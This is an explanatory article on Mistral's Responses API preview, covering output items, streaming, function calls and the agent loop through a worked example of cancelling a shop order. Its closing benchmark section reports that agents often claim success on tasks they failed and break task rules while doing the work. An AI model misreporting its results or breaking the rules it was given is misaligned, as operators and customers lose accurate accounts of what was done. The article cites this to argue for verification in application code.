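# Mistral's Responses API

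## What Mistral released, and the ideas needed to follow it

Mistral's Responses API lets a program send a request to a language model on Mistral's servers and receive the result in separate parts: the answer, the model's reasoning, and any requests to use other software. Mistral, a French AI company, released it to customers as a public preview in late October 2026. The exact date, 28 October, comes from EconoTimes' *Mistral AI Adds Responses API Preview Across Its Hosted Chat Models* (2026), a short news item. EconoTimes reports that the preview works with every chat model Mistral hosts, including its largest, Mistral Large 4, and that developers can use it to build agents, which are programs in which a model uses software tools to work through a task.

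Mistral describes the Responses API in one line of its documentation index, under the heading "Inference", alongside the older chat completions interface. A request can contain text, images and files. The model can call functions, and its output is text, which the API can stream piece by piece as the model produces it. Audio isn't listed, although Mistral accepts recordings through chat completions. Mistral also calls the API "stateless", meaning that its servers don't store the conversation between requests. OpenAI already had an interface called Responses, and its reference page is *Create a model response*.

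Public information about the release is limited. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry for 28 October, and in mid-November its newest entry was from 22 October, about a model from the company Z.ai. The changelog also did not mention the release of Large 4's weights at the end of October, which Mistral announced at length on its website, so the page was probably out of date. On 23 November the documentation index still listed the Responses API as being in public preview.

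On October 6, Mistral put Large 4 into preview. The model has 1 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), of which 49 billion are active at a time. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is a million tokens. Voxtral 3, a family of speech models, followed on October 20, along with Voice Agents, a service for spoken conversations. The day after the news of the Responses API, Mistral released Large 4's weights for anyone to download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

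### What "public preview" commits Mistral to

A public preview is a release that any customer can use before the provider declares the product generally available. Mistral describes its published lifecycle policy as a policy for models, which move from release to retirement in defined stages, so it does not appear to cover the Responses API. The index line on the API also gives no date for general availability. Mistral's treatment of its other products is a better guide to what the preview label means in practice.

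Large 4 is the nearest example. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks after the preview opened. The released version scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, up from 28%, with 30% fewer output tokens. Most developers would welcome that improvement, but Mistral also replaced the reasoning mode "None" with one named "Low", so anyone who had built on "None" in early October had to adapt to a different setting by the end of the month.

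Such changes matter more in an API than in a model, because a renamed field can stop a program from working, while a model that gets better at coding seldom breaks the program that uses it. General availability would reduce this risk but not remove it. In August 2025, for example, Mistral added a field to every piece of streamed output from its established completion interface, to defend against attackers who might infer a conversation's content from the lengths of its tokens. Mistral warned that the addition could break applications that parsed the output strictly.

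Mistral can also retire products quickly. It released version 4.0 of its document-reading model, OCR, on 23 June 2026. In its changelog entry of 29 September, it gave the next day as the retirement date and named version 4.1 as the replacement, at the same price. Mistral describes its Agents API, which dates from May 2025, as "about to be deprecated".

The Responses API preview is open, and developers can reasonably build and test on it today. The wait for general availability may not be long, since OCR 4.1 reached it about six and a half weeks after release. It would be prudent to keep the code that depends on the API's exact format in one place, so that if Mistral changes the format, only that code needs updating.

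### Requests, hosted models and tokens

An API, or application programming interface, is a defined way for one program to request something from another. A shop that wants a model to draft replies to its customers' emails needs an API rather than a chat window, because the shop's own software has to send the emails to the model and collect the drafts. The provider documents which requests it accepts, what each must contain and what comes back, and the developer writes code to match.

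Each kind of request goes to its own address, called an endpoint. Mistral's API specification lists, for example, /v1/models, which returns the models available to the user, and /v1/conversations, where a program can send the first message of a conversation. With each request, the program sends an API key, a secret string that Mistral uses to identify the customer.

Until January 2024, Mistral's API ignored parameters it did not support. According to Mistral, the API has since rejected requests containing them with the error "Extra inputs are not permitted". A single unsupported field can therefore make a request fail, so judging how similar two APIs are requires comparing their fields, not just their names.

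A hosted model runs on computers the provider controls, and customers send it requests and pay for use. Customers can also download some models' weights and run them themselves. Large 4 now allows both, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) emphasises that organisations can run it on their own servers. The Responses API is part of Mistral's hosted service, which is not included when the weights are downloaded. An organisation running Large 4 in its own data centre therefore has to supply its own interface.

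Taken literally, "all chat models hosted by Mistral" covers more than Mistral's own models. Mistral's model list also includes GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. EconoTimes names only Large 4, so a developer who wants to use one of the outside models should test it first. The phrase excludes models that don't chat, such as those that only transcribe speech or turn text into vectors for search.

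Models process text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word, and providers bill by the token. In an example from Mistral's older documentation, the question "Who is Albert Einstein?" is 8 tokens and the answer, a few paragraphs with a list of achievements, is 370, according to the usage data returned with the reply. Output usually costs more than input. For GLM 5.3 Flash, Mistral charges 15 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. At those rates, an exchange of this size would cost just under a fiftieth of a cent, nearly all of it for the answer. Costs become noticeable when a program sends long documents or, as agents do, many requests to finish one task.

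### A model that writes and an application that acts

On its own, a language model only produces tokens. Suppose a customer tells a shop that the kettle from order 1182 arrived broken. The model can reply "Your refund is on its way", but that reply doesn't issue the refund. Another program has to contact the payment system, and it needs more exact input than a friendly sentence.

A tool is software that an application makes available to a model, such as a function that looks up an order. The application sends the model a description of the tool along with a customer's message. If the tool is useful for the task, the model can respond with a function call instead of an ordinary answer. The call contains the function's name and the values to run it on. The application then decides whether to run the function.

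Mistral introduced function calling for two of its models in February 2024. The Responses API changes how the output is organized. According to EconoTimes, answers, reasoning and tool calls arrive as components that an application can process independently. The shop's software can show the answer to the customer and pass the function call to its order system without having to separate them first.

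Mistral's Agents API supports functions that the developer defines, as well as built-in tools that the developer doesn't have to run, for web search, running code, generating images and searching a document library. In its line on the Responses API, Mistral mentions only functions. Until Mistral documents more, it is safest to assume that the developer will have to supply and run the tools.

One function call is rarely enough. In the case of the broken kettle, the exchange might go like this:

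1. The shop's application sends the customer's message to the model, with descriptions of two functions, one for looking up orders and one for issuing refunds.
2. The model produces a call to the first function with the order number 1182. The application queries the shop's database and finds a kettle that cost €40 and arrived three days ago.
3. The application sends this result to the model in a second request. The model now produces a call to the refund function, for €40. The shop wants a person to check refunds of that size, so the application holds the call until an employee approves it, and only then contacts the payment system.
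4. A third request carries the confirmation back to the model, which writes a reply to the customer. There is no further function call, so the application stops.

In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model requests an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is finished. The example took three requests and two actions, and the model never had direct access to the database or the payment system. It could affect them only through code that the shop wrote, which could have blocked either action.

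The loop also needs a way to stop when things go wrong. A model may call the same function repeatedly, using more tokens each round. Mistral's documentation for its Agents SDK, a newer software library for building agents, includes a setting that limits how many steps an agent may take and an example program that halts an agent when it keeps repeating a call. Another example is a bank's support agent that can read customers' accounts and search the web. The program switches off web search once the agent has read private data, since a search query could carry that data out of the bank.

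Mistral calls this kind of software a harness. It defines an agent as "a model and a harness", configured with instructions and with capabilities such as tools. In a later announcement for Studio, its platform for building business applications, Mistral writes more loosely that an agent "investigates and acts". That fairly describes the model and harness together, but it is the harness that acts. A developer who builds an agent on the Responses API gets the model from Mistral, and has to write the harness or get one elsewhere.

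## How a response is divided into items

A response is the whole object that the API returns for one request. It contains a status, a token count and a list of items that make up the model's output. Each item is labeled by type, such as a message, a piece of reasoning or a function call. The input can also consist of items, since the application sends earlier ones back to the model along with new material, such as a function's result. The components that EconoTimes described in its report on the preview are very probably these items.

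Items are easy to confuse with messages, content chunks and streaming events. A message, which holds text for someone to read, is one type of item. A function call is an item but not a message. Mistral already makes this distinction in its Conversations API, where one endpoint returns a conversation's full history, including function calls, and another returns only the messages.

A content chunk is a piece of a message. A customer's message might contain a text chunk with a complaint and an image chunk with a photo of a broken kettle. OpenAI calls a chunk a "content part".

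A streaming event is a notice that the API sends while the model is still writing, for example to deliver the next few words. Events build up the items, and the client (the program that sent the request) can discard the events once the items are complete. Mistral also uses "chunk" in its changelog for a piece of streamed output, so developers have to work out from context which meaning applies.

### One message in Chat Completions

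Suppose a customer asks a shop to check whether order 1042 has shipped and to cancel it if it hasn't. The shop's application gives the model two functions, `get_order` and `cancel_order`. The model determines that it needs the order's status first, writes a message telling the customer it will check, and calls `get_order`.

Chat Completions, which Mistral still offers alongside the Responses API in Mistral AI's *Models and inference*, returns all of this as one assistant message. According to HexDocs' *Mistral*, the documentation of a library for calling Mistral from the Elixir programming language, a message has a role, content and an optional list of tool calls. A message that reports a function's result also has the identifier of the call it answers. When a model reasons, Mistral puts the reasoning inside the content, as a chunk of type `thinking`. In JSON, a text format that writes data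 as named fields, the reply would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": [
    {"type": "thinking", "thinking": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "I need the order's status first."}]},
    {"type": "text", "text": "I'll check whether order 1042 has shipped."}
  ],
  "tool_calls": [
    {"id": "k7Qm2Xr9A", "type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "get_order",
      "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"1042\"}"}}
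  ]
}
```

The message contains everything the model produced, but it stores text and reasoning in one place and calls in another, and no field records the order in which the model produced them. Here a reader can guess that "I'll check" came before the call.

The sequence is harder to guess if the model reasons about delivery, calls `get_order`, reasons about the shop's cancellation rules, and then calls a function that looks up those rules. A saved Chat Completions message keeps the two pieces of reasoning in order and the two calls in order, but a reader can't tell whether the model thought about the rules before or after it called `get_order`. MiroMind's *Responses API*, the documentation for that company's similar interface, describes outputs in which planning text alternates with tool calls until a final message. To fit such an output into one Chat Completions message, MiroMind would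 have to separate the plans from the calls.

Losing the order of text and tool calls matters little for a simple assistant. If a model writes some text, makes its calls and stops, a client can assume that order, and developers have built many working agents on Chat Completions. The order matters more when an application shows users an agent's work as it happens or keeps a log for someone to audit. A client that streams Chat Completions can record the order in which pieces arrive, but it has to store that order itself.

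Items are successive parts of one reply, whereas the entries in Chat Completions' top-level list, `choices`, are alternative replies to the same question. A developer who moves code to the new interface therefore can't just replace "the first choice" with "the first item". Mistral has let customers request several choices with the parameter `n` since November 2024, and charges for the input only once.

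### The same reply as a list of items

The example below shows how the reply about order 1042 would look as a response. It uses OpenAI's field names, which may differ from Mistral's. The values are made up, and some fields are left out to keep it short.

```json
{
  "id": "resp_01",
  "object": "response",
  "status": "completed",
  "output": [
    {"type": "reasoning", "id": "rs_01", "summary": []},
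    {"type": "message", "id": "msg_01",
     "role": "assistant",
     "status": "completed",
     "phase": "commentary",
     "content": [
       {"type": "output_text",
        "text": "I'll check whether order 1042 has shipped.",
        "annotations": []}]},
    {"type": "function_call", "id": "fc_01",
     "call_id": "call_01",
     "name": "get_order",
     "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"1042\"}",
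     "status": "completed"}
  ],
  "usage": {"input_tokens": 210, "output_tokens": 96,
            "total_tokens": 306}
}
```

At the top level, `id` identifies this response and `object` gives its type. The `status` "completed" means that the model has finished this response. The customer's request is still open, and nobody has looked up the order yet. In Chat Completions, a separate field, `finish_reason`, would be "tool_calls" here. In OpenAI's Responses format, the client has to check `output` for function calls to find out whether there is more to do.

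The `output` list contains items in the order the model produced them, so the reasoning item comes first. Its `summary` is empty because the application didn't request one.

The message has the role "assistant", as all output messages do. Its `content` is a list, which here has a single part of type `output_text`. If the model had cited web pages or files, the references would be in `annotations`.

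The function call has an `id` for the item and a `call_id` for the call. The application includes the `call_id` when it returns the result. The `arguments` field is a string containing JSON, which is why it has so many backslashes, and the client has to parse it separately from the rest of the response. Because the model generates this string, it could be malformed or contain an order number that the customer never mentioned, so the application should check it before using it.

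Finally, `usage` gives the token counts for billing. The real object is much larger than this example, with 39 top-level fields in OpenAI's version, but most clients need only a handful of them.

Mistral's other APIs give mixed evidence on whether its Responses API uses the same names as OpenAI's. Its Conversations API also returns a typed list, but in an example from Mistral the list is `outputs` rather than `output`, an answer has the type `message.output` rather than `message`, and the usage data counts `prompt_tokens` rather than `input_tokens`. For Chat Completions, however, Mistral copied OpenAI's structure. Mistral AI's *Migration guides* says that for most applications, switching from OpenAI means changing the client import, the initialization call and the model name. Since Mistral also took the name "Responses" from OpenAI, it seems more likely to have copied the field names as well.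 A client that compares an item's type with an exact string needs the exact names, and the quickest way to check them is to send one request that triggers a function call and print the whole response.

### How a client should read the list

A client should go through the list and decide what to do with each item by its type. In Python, the core of it can be short:

```python
calls = []
for item in response.output:
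    if item.type == "message":
        show(item.content)
    elif item.type == "function_call":
        calls.append(item)
    elif item.type != "reasoning":
        log_unknown(item)
history.extend(response.output)
```

The code shows messages to the user and collects function calls for later. It doesn't display reasoning items, and it logs anything it doesn't recognise. The last line saves every item in its original order, because Mistral's API is stateless and the client must resend the history with the next request.

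A common mistake is to treat the first item as the answer. Sample code on a page hosted by Mintlify, a documentation company, does this by printing the text from the first part of the first item's content. The sample works because it uses GPT-4o, which doesn't produce reasoning items. The same page suggests o3-mini and o1 as alternatives, but those models reason before answering, so the first item would normally be a reasoning item and the code would fail.

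OpenAI's Python and JavaScript libraries provide `output_text`, which joins the text of all messages in a response, so a client doesn't need to know their positions. But for order 1042 it returns "I'll check whether order 1042 has shipped", and a client that read only `output_text` would present this as the final answer.

The type also determines whether the client has to act. *Class ResponseOutputItem*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's Java library, describes a function call as "a tool call to run a function" and a web search call as "the results of a web search tool call". The application has to run the function, but OpenAI's servers have already done the search. MiroMind's tool call items also include the result, along with the name and arguments. Code that treated every type with "call" in its name as a request would try to repeat work the provider had already done. Only functions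 are listed for Mistral's Responses API, so this problem may not arise there yet, but Mistral could add built-in tools later.

New item types are added over time. An early version of OpenAI's JavaScript library, still available on the package site unpkg, includes items for functions, file search, web search, computer use and reasoning, but none for running code. OpenAI's *websocket events*, a newer reference page, includes code interpreter items. Mistral made a smaller change of the same kind in August 2025, when it added a field to its streamed output, though this didn't affect programs that used its official library. A client should therefore ignore unfamiliar fields and skip unfamiliar items.

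A client shouldn't skip every item it doesn't recognize. An unfamiliar item might be a request, such as one for a person's approval, and if the client skips it, the agent will wait forever or stop without explanation. If a response contains an unknown item but no final message and no function call that the client understands, it's better to report an error than to carry on.

### Difficult responses

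A response can contain more than one function call. If the customer had asked about orders 1042 and 1043, the model could have called `get_order` twice, in two items with different `call_id` values. According to *mistralai go*, a third-party Go library's documentation on pkg.go.dev, parallel tool calls are on by default in Mistral's Chat Completions. Developers should expect the same from the Responses API until they have tested it.

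Looking up two orders at once is harmless and saves a request. But if the model calls `get_order` and `cancel_order` together for order 1042, it writes the cancellation before it receives the order's shipping status. Listing `get_order` first doesn't express the customer's condition that the order be cancelled only if it hasn't shipped, and OpenAI's format has no field for such a condition. An application that ran every call in sequence would try to cancel the order either way. Turning parallel calls off makes this less likely but requires more requests. It is still safer for the shop to write `cancel_order` so that it refuses orders that have left the warehouse, since no setting guarantees that a model will check first.

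Text before a function call can also cause errors, because it looks like an answer. "I'll check whether order 1042 has shipped" is true when the customer reads it, but a model could also write "I've cancelled your order" before producing the call that is supposed to cancel it. An application can guard against this by showing the text as a progress note whenever the same response contains a function call.

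OpenAI has added an optional field for this purpose, called `phase`. OpenAI's reference page *Input Items* says the field labels an assistant message as either "commentary" or "final_answer". For models from about GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, OpenAI tells developers to send the label back with the message in later requests, because dropping it can make the model perform worse. Since the field is optional, a client can't rely on it alone. It is unclear whether Mistral has an equivalent, but a client can check for a function call without one.

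Output can also stop partway, when it reaches the maximum number of tokens. In OpenAI's format, the response's status is then "incomplete" instead of "completed", and the `incomplete_details` field gives the reason. OpenAI's messages also have their own status, which can be "incomplete", so a client can tell which message the limit cut short. A partial answer is often still worth showing, with a note that it is unfinished.

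An incomplete function call is useless and can cause harm. Suppose the arguments stop after `{"order_id": "104`. An ordinary JSON parser will reject this because the closing quotation mark and brace are missing. But some applications use lenient parsers that fill in missing punctuation to display arguments as they arrive. Such a parser would produce a valid request for order 104, which belongs to someone else. The client should check the status before parsing anything, then either repeat the request with a higher limit or tell the user that it failed.

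Some responses contain no message. This is usually normal, since a model often calls a function without writing any text first, and the application should show a progress indicator instead of an empty speech bubble. The message can also be missing because the model used its whole token allowance on reasoning, in which case the status is "incomplete" and the list may contain only a reasoning item. Repeating that request with the same limit is likely to waste the same number of tokens. In other responses, the message exists but has no ordinary text, because OpenAI's format puts a model's refusal in a content part of type `refusal`, and a client that reads only `output_text` will show nothing.

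A client also needs to distinguish a failed response from a rejected request. If something goes wrong after the model starts work, the response in OpenAI's format has the status "failed". If the request itself is invalid, there is no response, so there are no items to read. Mistral's API specification gives the error code 422 for invalid requests to its Conversations API, with an error object in place of the usual reply. The client should check for this error before looking for a list of items.

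### How streaming builds the items

In Mistral's example answer about Albert Einstein, the start and end times are about six seconds apart. Most chat applications request a stream and show the words as they arrive, so that users don't look at an empty screen for that long. In OpenAI's format, a request returns either a finished response or a stream of events, depending on how the client sends it. The Responses API also supports streaming, but Mistral's documentation index doesn't name the events.

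Each event has a type and some data. For order 1042, these are the main ones in OpenAI's format, in the order in which the client would first meet them:

| Event | What the client does |
|---|---|
| `response.created` | Starts a response with an empty list |
| `response.output_item.added` | Adds an unfinished item to the list |
| `response.output_item.done` | Marks an item as finished |
| `response.output_text.delta` | Appends a few words to the message |
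| `response.function_call_arguments.delta` | Appends a fragment to the call's arguments |
| `response.function_call_arguments.done` | Stores the full arguments |
| `response.completed` | Ends the response and records the token usage |

The events for adding and finishing an item occur three times here, once each for the reasoning, the message and the call. The client should use the identifiers in each event to match a fragment to its item, rather than assume that the fragment belongs to the most recent item. MiroMind, which follows OpenAI's streaming convention, lists an `item_id`, an `output_index` for the item's position in the list and a `content_index` for the position within a message. Every event also has a `sequence_number` that increases during the stream, so a client can detect a missing event.

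The client can display a text fragment such as "I'll check whe" at once, because the rest of the word will follow in a moment. With arguments, it should collect the fragments and wait for the event that marks them as complete before acting on them. The arguments for `get_order` might arrive as `{"order_id": "10` followed by `42"}`, so at first they seem to refer to order 10. Similarly, a refund of €40 might first appear as €4. The client must also parse and check the completed string, because "complete" only means that the model has stopped writing it.

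A client could run the function as soon as its item is finished, before the rest of the response arrives. This saves a little time and risks almost nothing for a lookup such as `get_order`, but for a cancellation it's safer to wait until the response ends, in case it fails or a later call conflicts with the cancellation.

Streams also end differently. Chat Completions streams close with a fixed marker that isn't JSON, and since January 2024 Mistral has put the token usage in the last chunk. In OpenAI's Responses convention, the final event marks the end of the stream. MiroMind lists `response.completed` and `response.failed` as the possible final events and warns that there is no separate marker. OpenAI's format also has `response.incomplete`, for output that hits the token limit. Code carried over from Chat Completions may wait for the old marker until the connection times out.

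If the connection drops before any closing event arrives, the client has only part of the response. It can keep the partial text on screen, but it should discard any function call whose arguments are unfinished. With a stateless API, it may not be able to fetch the missing part later, so it will probably have to send the request again. The model may then answer differently, or produce a call that the application has already run. Running a lookup twice is harmless, but before repeating a request that might lead to a cancellation or a refund, the application should check its records of what it has already done.

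## From a function call to an action

In a model API, a function call is only a request to run a function, whereas in ordinary programming, calling a function runs it. For order 1042, the action is the database query, which happens later and only if the shop's own code runs it.

Documentation often blurs the difference between requesting a function call and running the function. A Mistral quickstart uses the phrase "let a model call a Python function of yours", but the developer's program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

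### Who runs the tool

Some tools run on the provider's side. According to Mistral's specification, a request to start a conversation in its Conversations API runs both the model and its tools, then adds the response to the conversation. If the model calls a web search tool, Mistral's servers run the search during that request and the application receives notice only afterwards, so the customer has to set limits beforehand. For instance, an administrator can give Mistral a list of allowed or blocked websites for requests it makes on the organization's behalf.

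Connectors link Mistral's platform to a company's accounts on outside services. Mistral offers more than 60 ready-made connectors, according to its June 2026 announcement *Bringing more control over your connectors*. Customers can add others through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way of offering tools to models. A mistake made through a connector can change data in another company's system, so administrators can switch individual tools on or off for one workspace or the whole organization. They can also issue API keys that work only with certain connectors, which Mistral presents as a protection against impersonation.

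An API can let the client execute some tools and the server execute others. *Responses API*, Aleph Alpha's documentation for its interface in OpenAI's format, lists function tools, which the client executes, and MCP tools, which the server executes.

Mistral lists functions as the only type of tool for its Responses API, so a developer who wants web search can write a function, such as `search_web`, that passes the model's query to a search service. This takes more work than turning on a built-in tool, but the application receives every query before the search service does.

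### Declaring the two functions

The model can only request functions that the application has described to it. The application sends the descriptions with each request, in a list of tools. For order 1042, the list could look like this in OpenAI's format:

```json
"tools": [
  {"type": "function",
   "name": "get_order",
   "description": "Look up one of the customer's orders. Changes nothing.",
   "strict": true,
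   "parameters": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "order_id": {"type": "string",
                    "description": "Four digits, e.g. 1042"}},
     "required": ["order_id"],
     "additionalProperties": false}},
  {"type": "function",
   "name": "cancel_order",
   "description": "Cancel a whole order that has not shipped. Cannot be undone.",
   "strict": true,
   "parameters": {
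     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "order_id": {"type": "string"},
       "reason": {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["changed_mind", "too_slow", "other"]}},
     "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
     "additionalProperties": false}}
]
```

The model chooses between functions by their names and descriptions and never receives their code, so the descriptions need some care. For example, "Cancel a whole order" shows that `cancel_order` can't be used to remove one item.

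Each `parameters` field contains a JSON Schema, a standard way of describing what JSON data may contain. Both functions require an order number, `cancel_order` also requires one of three reasons, and neither accepts any other field. According to HexDocs, Mistral's Chat Completions interface puts a tool's name and description inside a nested `function` object, whereas OpenAI's Responses format puts them at the top level of the tool. Developers who move existing tools from Chat Completions to Responses may have to flatten them.

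Models usually follow a schema, but they can leave out a field or invent one. Some servers prevent this by constraining the output. Before the model writes each token, the server rules out every option that would break the schema. For example, after `{"order_id":` the model has to write a string, and after the closing brace it has to stop. In OpenAI's format, developers request this constraint with `"strict": true`. The *HTTP API reference* for mistral.rs describes the same setting. Despite its name, mistral.rs is not a Mistral product; independent developers built the server to run models on their own hardware.

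Since January 2025, Mistral has let customers impose a schema on a model's answers, a feature it calls custom structured outputs. The Responses API may also enforce schemas on function arguments, but developers would need to test this with a schema the model is likely to break. Even perfect enforcement would only control the form of the arguments, so the model could still supply the wrong order number, such as 1024 instead of 1042.

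### Looking up the order

The application now has the call to `get_order`, with the arguments in a string. Before it queries anything, it should check the call in roughly this way:

```python
def handle(call, customer):
    if call.name not in SCHEMAS:
        return {"error": "unknown function"}
    try:
        args = json.loads(call.arguments)
        validate(args, SCHEMAS[call.name])
    except (json.JSONDecodeError, ValidationError):
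        return {"error": "invalid arguments"}
    order = find_order(args["order_id"], owner=customer)
    if order is None:
        return {"error": "this customer has no such order"}
    if call.name == "get_order":
        return summarize(order)
    return cancel_with_approval(order, args["reason"])
```

The call to `find_order` is the most important line. It searches only the logged-in customer's orders, using the identity from the login session. The schema should leave out anything the application can already determine with certainty. If it had a `customer_id` field, the model would fill it in, and a customer who typed someone else's number into the chat might see that person's orders.

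The query finds that the warehouse has packed order 1042 but not shipped it. The application puts this into a new item:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "{\"order_id\": \"1042\", \"status\": \"packed\", \"items\": [\"kettle\", \"teapot\"], \"total_eur\": 64}"
}
```

The result has the same `call_id` as the function call, so the model can match the two. Position in the list wouldn't be enough, because an application may run several functions at once and finish them in a different order. According to Mistral's changelog, a model it released in April 2024 required a non-null identifier, and its chat interface has required an identifier with every result since 23 May 2024.

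The application then sends a second request. Because the API is stateless, this request must repeat the tools, the customer's message and the model's entire first output, including its reasoning, followed by the function's result. OpenRouter's *Responses API Beta*, which documents a stateless API in the same format, also tells developers to include the full history in each request.

### Cancelling it

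The second response contains a call to `cancel_order` for order 1042, with the reason "changed_mind" and a new identifier, `call_02`. Although the customer asked for the cancellation, they may have forgotten that the order includes a teapot, and a cancellation can't be undone. The application therefore holds the call and shows a button labelled "Cancel order 1042 (kettle and teapot, €64)?"

The shop should write that text from its own records. If the model wrote it, the text could name one order while the call cancelled another, and the customer would approve a cancellation that was never shown on the screen. For the same reason, the approval should apply only to this exact call. If the model later produces a call with a different order number, the application has to request approval again.

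The customer might press the button right away or the next morning. No server has to wait in the meantime, because the application has saved the list of items and can continue from it at any time. But the warehouse may keep processing the order, so the status `get_order` returned may be out of date, and the application must check it again just before cancelling.

If the order is still in the warehouse, the application cancels it and returns `{"cancelled": true, "refund_eur": 64}` under `call_02`. In its third response the model tells the customer that the shop has cancelled the order and will refund €64. There are no more function calls, so the loop ends.

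If the customer declines, the application still sends a result, `{"cancelled": false, "reason": "customer declined"}`. Without it, the history would contain a function call with no result, which OpenAI's API rejects with an error. If an interface accepted such a history, the model would have no record of whether the cancellation had gone through.

### Several calls, forced calls and forbidden calls

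When a response contains more than one call, the application returns a result for each in the next request. It can run lookups at the same time but should run calls that change data one at a time. OpenAI's format lets developers turn off parallel calls by setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false, but not every server that uses the format allows this. For example, mistral.rs documents the field but returns an error when it is set to false (*Create response endpoint*). A developer who depends on single calls should check that Mistral's preview accepts the setting, and should still write code that handles multiple calls.

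Another setting, `tool_choice`, controls whether the model calls functions. With "auto", the model decides. With "none", it can only write text. A developer can also require the model to call some function or a specific one.

Forcing a call is useful when the application needs data rather than conversation, for example to sort every incoming email by calling `file_complaint`. But if the customer hasn't given an order number, a model that must call `get_order` will have to make one up. And if the setting stays on for later requests, the model must call the function every time and can never write its answer, so the application should go back to "auto" after the first round.

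The simplest way to prevent a particular call is often to leave the function out of the list. The shop can send only `get_order` at first and add `cancel_order` once the lookup shows that the order hasn't shipped. If both functions were available from the start, the model could request the cancellation in the same response as the lookup.

### When a function fails

Suppose the warehouse shipped the order while the customer was deciding. The cancellation fails, and the application returns the failure as an ordinary result: `{"cancelled": false, "reason": "already shipped", "return_days": 30}`. The model can then explain how to send the parcel back. A bare "error" would leave out the information the model needs to do this, and a full technical error report might reveal details of the shop's systems to the customer.

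The model can often correct a malformed order number if the function's result describes the error. It can't fix a database that is briefly unavailable, so the application should retry the call itself before using a request to report the failure to the model.

A timeout is harder to handle. If the payment system doesn't respond within ten seconds, the refund may or may not have gone through. Returning "failed" could lead the model to request the refund again, and the customer might get €128. The application should check the refund's status with the payment system and return "outcome unknown" until it gets an answer.

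Many payment systems also accept an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the system can recognise a repeat and not process it twice. Using the `call_id` as the key protects only against repeats of the same call. If the connection to Mistral drops and the application resends its request to the model, the model may generate a call for the same refund with a new `call_id`, and the payment system would treat it as a new refund. A key based on the shop's own data, such as "refund for cancelled order 1042", stays the same even when the `call_id` changes.

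Keys have limits too. Layer, a company that offers one of Mistral's models through its own API, describes its rules in *Mistral Medium 3.5*. After a server error, or while a request is still running, Layer blocks repeats for 120 seconds, and then a retry runs again. Layer calls this protection "best effort" because it can lose a record early. An occasional duplicate does little harm when the request generates a picture, but for refunds the shop's own records remain the safer check.

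### Limiting the number of rounds

The agent loop needs a limit on its rounds, and the right limit depends on the task. The example request in mistral.rs' documentation sets `max_tool_rounds` to 4. Zapier, whose software connects business applications, allows agents 50 steps per task in a benchmark described below. It reports that they rarely need them all. Order 1042 took three requests, so a limit of eight or ten would leave a support assistant room for harder cases.

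The total number of input tokens in a loop grows faster than the number of requests, because every request repeats what came before. If the first request has *c* input tokens and each round adds *d*, then *n* requests use *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens at the start and 300 more per round, 4 requests use 5,800 input tokens and 50 requests use 417,500, so 12.5 times as many requests use about 72 times as many tokens.

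When the application reaches the limit, it can send one last request with `tool_choice` set to "none", so the model has to write to the customer with the information it has. This request should include a note that the task is unfinished, or the model may well report that everything is done.

### A place to check

Since every action passes through the application's code, the developer can put all the checks there. The developer can make the shop's code refuse a cancellation on a holiday, or stop all cancellations when something looks wrong, without changing the model or its instructions. Even a persuasive customer can't get around these rules, because the conversation can't change the code.

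The same code can log each call. The log should include the arguments, the decision, the person who approved it, and the result. Mistral's own audit logs cover only actions within a customer's organization on two of its products, Studio and Vibe, so they would not record a cancellation in the shop's database.

Developers have to judge which actions need a person's approval. If employees have to confirm every lookup, they will soon start approving requests without reading them. It makes more sense to let lookups run without approval and require it only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. Mistral's Agents SDK has approval features, but developers who use the Responses API directly have to build the pause for approval themselves.

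### Valid calls that are still wrong

None of these checks can establish that a call does what the customer wanted. If the same customer has also placed order 1024, a call to cancel that order by mistake still has the right form, refers to a real order and comes from its owner. Only the customer is likely to notice the mistake, when looking at the button.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* measures how often agents make such mistakes in office work. Each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets. The agent gets one message and works without asking questions. In one example, it has to mark a deal with "Meridian Corp" as won, but the records also contain Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. It also has to find the company's rules for announcing deals in an email and use the newer of two exchange rates. Fixed checks then examine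 the resulting data. These include checks that the right team got the news and that the wrong teams did not, so an agent cannot pass by emailing everybody.

Zapier counts a task as complete only if every check passes. Even the best models often fail by that standard. In customer support, the field closest to the shop's, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, at 46%.

Agents often report success on tasks they have failed, which is more worrying than the score. In one analysis by Zapier, Anthropic's Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, so these shares may have changed. Zapier's scoring ignores the agent's reply, and developers should do the same when checking whether an action succeeded. The shop's application should treat order 1042 as cancelled when its database shows the cancellation, whatever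 the model has told the customer.

*Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a variant of this test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The variant uses Zapier's 657 private tasks but scores a model by the share of objectives it completes without breaking any of the task's rules, so a model can earn credit for part of a task. The preview version of Mistral Large 4 scored 60% on AutomationBench in Artificial Analysis's index, against 50% for Meta's Muse Spark Open, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 devancé d'un point par Muse Spark Open* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article from the French outlet ActuIA. Large 4 used 200 million tokens to complete the whole index, compared with 110 million for Muse Spark Open.

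The best models do considerably better. Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with 79.3%. It completes 94% of objectives if rule violations are ignored, so it loses most of its points by doing the work in a forbidden way. A check in the application can catch this kind of error if the developer has written the rule into the code. Small older models such as Gemma 3 27B have almost no violations, probably because they do too little to break any rules.

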